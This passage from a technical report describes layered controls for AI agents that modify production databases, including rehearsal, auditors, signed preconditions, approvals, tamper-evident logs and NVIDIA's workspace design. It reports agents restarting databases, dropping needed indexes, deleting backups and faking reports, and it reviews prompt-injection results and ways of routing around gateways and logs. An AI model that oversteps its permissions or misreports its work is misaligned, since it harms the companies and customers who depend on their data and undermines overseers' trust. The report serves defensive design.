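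PostgresAI tested current models on live pairs of databases, each with a primary server and a replica, under load. Acting alone, the models caused 13 measured harms. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, but it restarted the database in all five repeats of one task, violating an unstated rule against doing so. Grok 4.7 dropped indexes that looked unused on the primary, although queries on the replica depended on them.

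The company then replayed the models' changes through a design with three separate roles. An AI analyst proposes a change but can't write to production. A fixed program rehearses the change on a two-server copy and is the only component that can apply it. A second AI model, the auditor, reviews the evidence from the rehearsal. Together, the rehearsal and the auditor blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others.

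These figures are biased in the design's favour, because PostgresAI replayed changes it had already collected instead of testing new ones. Thirteen harms is also a small sample, so at the 95% confidence level, 12 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate as low as 64%. PostgresAI sells database tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result too. The individual failures are more useful than the figures, because a team can add each one to its own rehearsal. For the billing migration, the copy should include a replica, tables of realistic size and a slow report running in the background.

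### Undo in an agent's runtime

GoEX was an early attempt to build recovery into the software that runs an agent. Patil and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the code beforehand. Their runtime therefore lets a person review the outcome and undo the action where possible. For actions that can't be undone, it uses damage confinement, which restricts the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read email but not send it.

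Keeping an old version of everything would take a lot of storage, so GoEX groups actions into commits and saves the state only at each commit. A user can also ask for a group to be atomic, so that either every action succeeds or the system returns to its starting state.

Judging an agent's actions afterwards works well for edits to its copy of the code, where tests show the result within minutes, but less well for changes to the production database. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may arrive late, after other work has built on the mistake. If the new code miscalculates tax for a week, the company has to correct the invoices, the payments and the tax return.

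Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, let an agent try a repair and keep it only if the system is no worse afterwards. STRATUS repairs faults in cloud services with four agents. Two only observe and diagnose, one makes changes, and one undoes them. It scores the severity of a state $s$ as

$$\mu(s) = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L,$$

where $A$ is the number of active alerts, $V$ the number of broken service guarantees, $L$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w$ are positive. A repair attempt then runs as a transaction:

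1. STRATUS records the current state and takes a lock, so no other agent can make changes.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. Each one must have a matching undo command, or STRATUS refuses it.
3. STRATUS calculates the severity again. If it is no higher than before and the system has not crashed, the changes stay.
4. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, latest first, and the repair agent can try another plan.

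STRATUS converts some dangerous commands into safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent tries to delete it. In one example, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. When a faulty image raises the severity from 15 to 30, STRATUS returns the system to a severity of 15.

STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents on two cloud repair benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The comparison used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, which are now old models. Chen and colleagues credit much of the gain to undo and retry, because an agent without undo can get stuck in a state that its own failed attempt created.

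They also prove that the severity never exceeds its starting value, but the proof applies only between transactions and assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. Customers can still experience a severity of 30 during a transaction. The lock keeps out other agents but not customers, so restoring the billing database to its earlier state would erase invoices that customers had paid in the meantime. Chen and colleagues list application data and outside systems among the cases where perfect undo remains difficult.

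The score matters just as much. STRATUS would keep a migration that set every tax exemption to zero, because the change would trigger no alert and break no machine. For the billing repair, the score would have to include a business measure, such as the difference between invoice totals under the old and new code.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) applies more of its safeguards before the action. Its planning agent can express a repair only in a small language with seven kinds of operation. A small trusted program checks each proposal's scope, type of effect and conflicts with other repairs. It returns the reason for any rejection, and the agent gets up to three attempts. This works even if the agent is untrustworthy, but somebody has to choose seven operations that are safe in every permitted combination. Restarts are easier to express in such a language than changes to a company's tax data.

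Evidence from real operations is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, recommends undo, among other practices, for agent applications. It found that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with only one production study.

### Signed preconditions for one declared change

A severity score measures the system after the change. Some facts should be certain beforehand, such as whether the tests passed, and an agent could report them wrongly. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that independent services sign these facts. The agent collects the signatures but has no authority to deploy anything itself:

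1. The agent declares what it intends to do. A central hub returns a random identifier for that one intention and a list of required facts.
2. The agent asks each source to check its fact. The source signs the answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, and refuses the request if any fact is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the facts. If they satisfy it, the hub carries out the action or issues a narrow permission for it.

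In the paper's deployment example, the build service, the code review system and a security scanner each sign a statement. The Cedar policy requires passing tests, at least 80% test coverage, two approvals, no unresolved comments and no serious vulnerabilities. The agent can't reuse yesterday's test result, because that result carries a different identifier.

The hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true. If the build service runs the billing tests against an empty database, the tests pass, the service signs the result, and the hub allows a migration that fails on real invoices. Someone who steals the build service's signing key can get the same approval without running any tests. Salfeld-Nebgen assumes that sources are honest and competent. The log keeps the signed statements behind every decision, so once the company discovers the fault, it can list each deployment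 that relied on that source.

A second source can reduce the risk if it checks the fact in a different way. For example, the migration service could run its own test on a copy of production and sign the result. A second build server would add little if it read the same faulty configuration as the first.

In the example, the build service's message includes the test coverage and confirms that the tests passed, but it contains no hash of the tested code, so the agent could test one version and deploy another. To prevent this, every source should sign the hash of migration 212, as the test server does under *Authenticated Workflows*, and the hub should check that the signed hash matches the migration it applies.

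Precondition checks cannot establish that an agent's purpose is good, even when the facts they rely on are correct. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could split a harmful plan into steps that each meet their preconditions, and recommends human review of unusual patterns.

### What a person's approval adds

NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* recommends that a person approve every agent action that changes a system, including merging code and updating tickets. This is a cautious way to begin, but if a company keeps the rule for long, its engineers will see many harmless requests for each dangerous one.

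Of the 391 changes in PostgresAI's replay, 13 did measured harm, so a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have been right about 97% of the time. A tired reviewer can therefore get into the habit of approving requests and hear no complaints for months. A sandbox that reduces permission prompts, as Anthropic's did, also helps because it leaves reviewers more time for each request.

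The same test shows how evidence can mislead a reviewer, although its reviewers were models. GLM-5.3 saw a quick, successful rehearsal on a small table and approved a change that would have locked a large one. Claude Haiku 5.5 reacted to meaningless variation in the measurements and blocked almost everything. A person who sees only a green tick could make GLM-5.3's mistake just as easily. The approval screen for the billing migration should therefore show the statements, the size of the table and the lock time on the copy. All of this should come from the migration service, because the agent's own summary is poor evidence, given that the Replit agent had produced fake data and reports.

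The approval required should depend on the type of action. The agent can edit its own copy of the code without asking. One engineer can approve adding a database column, while dropping one can require two people. A second reviewer helps most when they examine different evidence from the first, because two reviewers who read the same misleading summary will probably make the same mistake.

A company can test its reviewers by occasionally submitting a harmful migration that the migration service will discard even if someone approves it. If an engineer catches all 20 such migrations, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because an engineer with that miss rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). Missing several would show that the approval step gives little protection.

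The agent must also be unable to approve its own changes. Crane asks for confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message, or through another step that an agent can't complete. A button on a web page isn't enough if the agent controls the engineer's browser.

### When the system changes after approval

Suppose the engineer approves the migration at 6 p.m. and the service applies it at 9 the next morning. Overnight, a colleague adds a different column with the same name. The approval is genuine, but the table has changed since the engineer gave it.

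Salfeld-Nebgen suggests a short expiry time or a second check immediately before the action. For the billing migration, the approval should include a hash of the migration and a hash of the table's definition. The migration service then takes these steps:

1. It locks the table, or gives up after two seconds.
2. It hashes the table's current definition.
3. If either hash differs from the approved one, it releases the lock and asks for a new approval.
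4. If both match, it applies the migration before releasing the lock.

The service checks and acts under one lock, so nobody can alter the table's definition in between. The hash does not cover the rows, which change with every payment. If the migration depends on the rows, for example by assuming that no invoice has two exemption codes, the service must also test that assumption under the lock.

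### Backups beyond the agent's authority

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. Crane reported that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so one request appeared to remove both. Abdelwahab explained that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway now delays deleting backups too.

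The billing company should keep its backups in a separate account that neither the agent nor the migration service can log in to. The production database can add new copies there but not change or delete old ones. No agent should run under the logins of engineers who manage that account, because it might find their tokens, as the agent at PocketOS did.

The less often the company makes backups, the more data it can lose. PocketOS's usable backup was three months old, so its customers at first lost three months of bookings. Keeping backups longer helps when damage isn't noticed right away. If the company deletes backups after seven days but takes ten days to discover that a migration altered old invoices, every remaining copy contains the error.

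The company also has to practise restoring data. In both the Replit and PocketOS cases, the customer believed for a time that recoverable data was gone. The engineer would know before an emergency how much can be restored, and how quickly, if a monthly test restored the invoices table to an empty server, counted the rows and recorded the time taken.

### Emergency access

Checks that fail closed can block a repair as well as an attack. If the hub or the policy gateway stops working while invoices are failing, no migration can go through. Oswal and Cadeddu list this among the drawbacks of their design.

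The company therefore needs an emergency account that bypasses the gateway. A person, never an agent, should hold it. Opening it should require a second person and alert the security team. Access should expire within an hour or so and should not extend to the backups. If engineers start using the account every week, the ordinary rules are probably too strict.

Before using the account, the engineer should stop the agent, or the two may change the same table at once. Oswal and Cadeddu's system has a kill switch that it checks before every action, so the agent's next request fails even if its credential is still valid. The switch doesn't stop a migration the database is already running, so the engineer has to cancel it in the database, then check which statements took effect before starting the manual repair.

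## How the layers work together and what tests of them found

The emergency account is for when the gateway is down. Otherwise, the billing agent's change has to pass through every layer in turn. The change, migration 212, adds the `exemption_code` column to the invoices table and goes through eight steps from the engineer's request to the final record.

### One migration from request to record

The harness, credential proxy and migration service run on the attested worker, outside the sandbox where the agent's scripts run.

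| Component | Input | Output | If it stops working | If its output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorization server | Engineer's login, agent's workload identity | Two-hour token for this repair | The repair does not start | The agent holds permissions it does not need |
| 2. Sandbox | Copy of the code, test database | Two edited files and migration 212 | The agent cannot run code | A script reaches the harness or an outside address |
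| 3. Test server | Migration 212 and the edited code | Signed test result | The migration waits | A faulty migration carries a valid signature |
| 4. Gateway | Tool call, token, parsed migration, test result, task history | Allow or deny | The migration waits | A forbidden operation goes ahead |
| 5. Engineer, using the migration service | Preview and rehearsal on a copy | Approval for one migration and one table definition | The migration waits | The engineer approves a harmful change |
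| 6. Verifier and key service | Fresh quote from the worker | Key to the database password | The worker gets no key | Altered software gets the key |
| 7. Migration service | Approval, five-minute token, database session | New column in `invoices` | Nobody knows at first whether the change took effect | The live table is wrong |
| 8. Log service | Signed statements from the other components | New entries in the audit log | No further changes can start | An investigator reaches false conclusions |

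The worker requests the key after the approval, not before, so that a migration that waits overnight still depends on evidence from that morning.

Each component fails closed, so when one stops working, the company mostly loses time. The migration route depends on eight services, counting the verifier and key service separately. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all eight are available only $0.999^8 \approx 99.2\%$ of the time. The route would then be down for about 70 hours a year, compared with nine hours for a single service. The agent could still read logs and edit code during most of that time.

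Wrong outputs are more dangerous, and how many layers can still catch one depends on the kind of harm. Suppose the agent follows the instruction in the log to copy the customer table to an outside address. The sandbox contains no customer table, the token doesn't permit reading one, and the network rules block the address. A check on the task's history, such as PCAS or Tether, could add a fourth obstacle.

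Not every one of the eight steps protects against every mistake. Suppose the agent has misunderstood the tax rules, and its edited code writes the wrong exemptions into the new column. The token is valid, the worker is running release 41, and the migration adds one column, as the gateway's rules allow. Only the tests, the engineer's review and a staged release can catch the mistake, and the agent may have written the tests with the same misunderstanding.

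### What the audit record can prove

An entry for migration 212 might contain these fields, with shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "request": "apply migration 212 (7c1e...) to invoices",
  "identity": ["engineer-38", "agents/repair", "migrations"],
  "policy": "billing-rules version 17 (52b0...)",
  "decision": "allow",
  "attestation": "release 41, verified 09:02:11",
  "effect": "added exemption_code, 09:02:14"
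}
```

The policy version matters because the company will keep editing its rules. If an auditor asks next spring why the gateway allowed this migration, the rules in force then may lead to a different decision than version 17 did. NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* ties each action to a person, a workspace, an agent and a single tool call. Adding the tool call's identifier to this entry would let an investigator match it to the kernel's records of the same call.

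A signature shows that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the entries around it are still there. The log service therefore gives each record $r_i$ a hash that also covers the previous entry's hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i).$$

The toy function from measured boot, $h_{\text{new}} = (10\,h_{\text{old}} + r) \bmod 97$, shows what this detects. The chain starts at 0, and the records are 21 for a refused migration, 34 for an approval and 50 for the applied change.

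| What happens | Records in the log | Final hash |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 21, 34, 50 | 65 |
| Someone edits the refusal | 22, 34, 50 | 68 |
| Someone deletes the refusal | 34, 50 | 2 |
| Someone swaps the last two entries | 21, 50, 34 | 15 |
| Someone deletes the last entry | 21, 34 | 50 |
| An action bypasses the log | 21, 34, 50 | 65 |

An auditor who has kept the value 65 can detect every edit, deletion and swap in the table. Without that saved value, the auditor would miss the deletion of the last entry, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. An attacker with the signing keys could also rewrite an old entry undetected by recomputing all the later hashes. The company should therefore copy the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes, although entries newer than the last copy would still be exposed to these attacks.

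The bypassing action leaves the hash at 65 because the hash is calculated only from records that reached the log. If `repair.py` reaches the database without going through the gateway, the log gains no entry, and the chain looks the same as if the script had done nothing. A stronger hash function would not detect this either. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* treats any route around the enforcement layers as an architectural defect, but someone still has to find the route.

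One way to detect changes that bypass the gateway is to compare the audit log with an independent count. For example, if the database's own log lists 14 structural changes for the month and the audit log lists 13, one change did not go through the gateway. The comparison fails if the same attacker can edit both logs.

The company can also make logging a condition of the change. The migration service first requests an entry with the effect left blank, and proceeds only when the log service returns that entry's hash. After the migration, it adds a second entry that records the effect. If the service crashes in between, the log will contain only the first entry. This signals the service to inspect the table before it tries again, which avoids applying the migration twice.

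The agent must not have access to the log. Sentry (NVIDIA, 2026) monitors agents and keeps tamper-evident records on BlueField-4, a network processor separate from the server's main processor, so an attacker who takes over the server's operating system does not automatically gain control of the records.

### NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace

NVIDIA's *Secure Agent Workspace Reference Design*, last updated on June 1, 2026, is a plan with some working parts that a company adapts to its own systems. Each employee gets a virtual machine where the agent and its tools run. The employee's laptop only displays the work, so the agent can continue when the laptop is closed.

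NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* divides the design into two phases. Phase I puts controls outside the virtual machine: company login through an access broker, approved machine images, a network allowlist, human review of writes, and logging. A company can deploy this phase with tools it probably already has. Phase II adds controls inside the machine, mainly through the OpenShell runtime, which enforces a signed set of rules. According to NVIDIA, Phase II should also check before every action that the rules are active, which would detect a sandbox that had silently failed to start.

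NVIDIA's OpenShell sets file and process limits when it creates a sandbox, and nobody can change them during the run. Operators can update the network rules and model-call routing while the agent works. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests, and for some protocols it can allow a read but refuse a write to the same service. It also serves as the credential proxy. A separate policy prover uses automated reasoning to look for actions that the rules permit but the operator's limits forbid.

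Every workspace has its own stop switch, which stops the virtual machine and invalidates the employee's session with the access broker, according to NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model*. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* requires the broker to drop that session within seconds. According to NVIDIA's *Red Hat OpenShift Virtualization Reference Implementation*, an operator can also withdraw the employee's login, remove the network route, change the policy or rebuild the image. As with Oswal and Cadeddu's kill switch, the operator would still have to cancel any database migration already running.

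NVIDIA is explicit about how much the adopter has to supply:

| Area | What the reference design implements | What the adopter supplies or connects |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Creation of virtual machines, lifecycle controls, stop switch | Virtualisation platform, base image, access broker, image-signing certificates |
| Runtime | OpenShell sandbox, policy engine, network enforcement, routing of model calls | Kernel security features, container or microVM runtime |
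| Policy | Tools for writing and signing rules, a check on each call | Root signing certificates, distribution channel |
| Identity | Agent registration, short-lived credentials | Company login, identity broker, hardware attestation provider |
| Secrets | Credential proxy | Secret store, adapters for each outside service |
| Audit | Events from all three layers of the design | Log storage, alert rules |

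The adopter also has to publish a data-classification policy before turning agents on. The adopter is responsible for hardware attestation too, so deploying the design alone does not provide the evidence in step 6 of the billing migration. It does not provide the staged release either, since NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not* says the design does not replace code review or change management.

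NVIDIA's claim that Phase II survives a compromise of the operating system inside the virtual machine is too strong for a default deployment, because an attacker with full control of that system could replace the program that checks the signed rules without changing the rules. In its threat model, NVIDIA says that the credential proxy *can* run where such an attacker would not get its secrets, and places it outside the virtual machine for regulated customers. A company that does not isolate the proxy this way should assume the attacker would get the secrets too. NVIDIA treats a compromised hypervisor as out of scope, although confidential computing is an optional addition.

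The software's maturity is also unclear. An undated copy of OpenShell's introduction on ecosyste.ms describes it as alpha software for one developer, one environment and one gateway. NVIDIA now describes a gateway that manages many sandboxes for separate teams, so that warning may no longer apply. A company should check the current release notes before relying on the separation between teams.

### Controlled Autonomy: adding controls one at a time

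In a layered design, it is hard to tell how much each layer contributes. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues tried to separate these contributions by running the same requests through six configurations (*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, November 2026).

The test used 2,000 generated structured requests, each with attributes such as a role, tool, tenant (one of several customers sharing a system) and risk scores. Of these, 1,093 were attacks from eight families, 555 were legitimate requests that the system should allow, and 352 were harmless in intent but exceeded the requester's permissions. The test did not involve a language model.

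The external policy had a limit on a combined risk score and four fixed rules, including one on whether the requester's role could use the tool.

| Configuration | Attacks blocked, of 1,093 | Legitimate requests refused, of 555 | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based permissions | 737 (67.4%) | 0 | Under 0.001 ms |
| Permissions, limited to the requester's own tenant | 790 (72.3%) | 0 | Under 0.001 ms |
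| External policy and risk score | 815 (74.6%) | 26 (4.7%) | Under 0.001 ms |
| Policy and signed credentials | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) | Under 0.001 ms |
| Policy and attestation | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) | Under 0.001 ms |
| All checks, with a signed record of each decision | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) | 0.097 ms |

The full set of checks stopped 86 more attacks than role-based permissions did. Limiting requests to the requester's own tenant, which any well-configured system already does, stopped 53 of those and caused no false refusals. The external policy stopped only 25 more and refused 26 legitimate requests.

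The totals hide large differences between the families:

| Attack family | Attacks | Succeeded with role-based permissions | Succeeded with all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | 151 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to another tenant | 91 | 53 | 0 |
| Compromised credentials | 101 | 9 | 0 |
| Data theft | 130 | 13 | 13 |
| Tool abuse | 192 | 42 | 40 |
| Policy conflict | 77 | 45 | 37 |
| Prompt injection | 206 | 101 | 96 |
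| Memory poisoning | 145 | 93 | 84 |

The checks work when an attack changes something they can compare, such as a tenant or a signature, but do little against a request that uses a permitted tool on permitted data for a hostile purpose. The wrong tax code in the billing repair would get through for the same reason. The percentages are weak evidence about real attacks, because Ali and colleagues invented the requests and wrote the rules. One part of the risk score was random noise, so a better-informed score might have caught more.

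In the first table, every attack with a bad credential also had a tampered measurement, so signed credentials and attestation appear interchangeable. When the researchers assigned the two faults independently, across ten generated sets, the credential check caught 61 of the 92 attacks that had passed the policy and the attestation check caught 58. Together they caught all 92, which is better evidence for using both checks than the main results are.

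With the risk limit at 60 instead of 75, the system blocked 92 more attacks but also refused 77 more legitimate requests, which raised the false-refusal rate to 18.6%. At a limit of 25, it blocked 99.9% of attacks but refused 90% of legitimate requests.

The experiment provides no evidence about hardware protection. Its isolation step was a stand-in that hashed the request within the same process without isolating anything. Its attestation used a key shared by the signer and the checker, so anyone able to check a report could also forge one. The prototype would also accept an exact copy of an earlier valid request, because its tokens never expired and it kept no list of used identifiers.

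Ali and colleagues also replayed recorded tool calls from the AgentDojo benchmark through a gateway with two rules. The destination of a call had to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory, and high-risk actions such as deletion needed a matching word in the request. The gateway blocked 523 of the 588 cases (88.9%) where the attacker's goal required an action with side effects. It allowed every necessary call in 91 of 97 ordinary tasks. One attack it missed sent a phishing link to a genuine colleague, whose address was in the directory. Because the calls were recorded, the test does not show how a live agent would respond to a refusal.

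### Weaknesses that IBM's testers found

Invented requests can't reveal how a company will misconfigure its own products. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, report on two proprietary agent products that IBM Research's security team tested in 2025. They found four broad weaknesses:

- **Approval as a boundary.** One development team held that a user who started the agent had consented to everything it did. But the agent can read text that the user's screen does not display. Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all input as untrusted and checking each tool call against a fixed structure and policy.
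- **Filtering commands by their text.** A permitted command may have functions that the filter's author overlooked. Access rules should consider the user, the data and the task, and the kernel should enforce its own limits underneath.
- **Relying on existing cloud security.** The monitoring did not flag harmful actions because they came from a trusted internal service. The remedies are accounts with few permissions, filters on traffic in both directions, and images without leftover secrets.
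- **Incomplete records.** The products did not always log the agent's reasoning, actions and results, which makes it harder to find out why an agent misbehaved. They need logging built for agents.

Two products are too few to estimate how common these faults are, and both may have changed since 2025. The advice on access rules fits Ali and colleagues' results, in which limiting requests to one tenant was the most effective addition.

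The first three weaknesses also share a cause. The approval step, the command filter and the monitoring all treated the agent as trusted, so an attacker who controlled its input could exploit that trust in all three.

### Failures that disable several layers

Suppose four layers each miss a certain attack one time in ten. If their misses are independent, the attack gets past all four with probability $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000. Now let $c$ be the probability of a failure that disables every layer at once, and $m_i$ the probability that layer $i$ misses the attack by itself. The attack then succeeds with probability

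$$P = c + (1-c)\prod_i m_i.$$

With $c = 0.001$, this is about 0.0011, eleven times the earlier value. Adding a fifth layer of the same quality reduces it only to about 0.00101, while halving $c$ reduces it to 0.0006. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company with several layers should look for shared failures before adding another.

A shared administrator account is the most obvious way for all the layers to fail at once. Suppose one login can edit the verifier's reference values, the gateway's rules, the network allowlist and the audit log. Someone who steals it can approve an altered image, permit its requests, open a route to an outside server and delete the evidence, without exploiting any software flaw. A company should give these four systems separate administrators and require a second person to approve changes to the rules. In a small company a few engineers may run everything,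 but the account that edits the rules should at least not be able to delete the log.

NVIDIA's access broker is another shared point, because it carries the workspace's traffic to and from both the employee and the company's network. NVIDIA warns that a route around it would mean "bypass = bypass-everything". The stop switch also works partly through the broker, so operators need a way to stop the virtual machine that doesn't depend on the broker.

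The migration parser is a less visible example in the billing repair. If the approval screen and the audit record use the same list of operations as the gateway, a column drop that the parser misses will be absent from all three. The rehearsal provides an independent check because the migration service can compare the copy's table definition before and after the migration, which shows the missing column regardless of the parser's output.

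The worker is also a shared point of failure because it runs the harness, the credential proxy and the migration service. A kernel flaw such as Copy Fail could expose all three. Moving the proxy and the migration service to a second attested worker would separate them from the harness, but it would require one more machine and one more check. NVIDIA (2026) uses a similar separation, running OpenShell on the server's main processor and Sentry on the separate BlueField-4.

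### The delay over 200 tool calls

A longer repair might take 200 tool calls. Published figures allow a rough estimate of what the protections would add. Omega's model took 1.67 seconds per response, so 200 responses take about 334 seconds. The estimate compares three arrangements:

- **Light:** the policy check runs inside an existing process, and the task uses one microVM and one attestation.
- **Middle:** a remote service makes each policy decision, but the task still uses one microVM and one attestation.
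- **Heavy:** every call gets a remote decision, a new microVM and a new attestation.

| Source of delay | Published figure | Light | Middle | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy decision | 0.097 ms in process (Ali and colleagues), 53 ms remote (Uchibeke) | 0.02 s | 10.6 s | 10.6 s |
| MicroVM start | 150 ms (Pillar Security) | 0.15 s | 0.15 s | 30 s |
| Attestation | 200 ms (Sharma's estimate) | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 40 s |
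| **Total** | – | **0.4 s** | **11 s** | **81 s** |
| Compared with model time | – | 0.1% | 3% | 24% |

These figures come from different machines, and their sum leaves out network transit, waiting for busy services, and a confidential virtual machine's start time and slowdown of ordinary work. PCAS, with its measured overhead of about 20%, would add over a minute here, more than the middle arrangement's other checks combined.

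False refusals may add more delay than fast checks do. At the 4.7% rate in Ali and colleagues' test, the policy would wrongly refuse about nine of 200 legitimate calls. If the agent needed one extra model response to recover from each, the refusals would add 16 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for the checks themselves. Some refusals would take longer because only a person could resolve them. If the engineer takes ten minutes to approve migration 212, that wait alone is longer than all 200 model responses and the heavy arrangement's checks combined.
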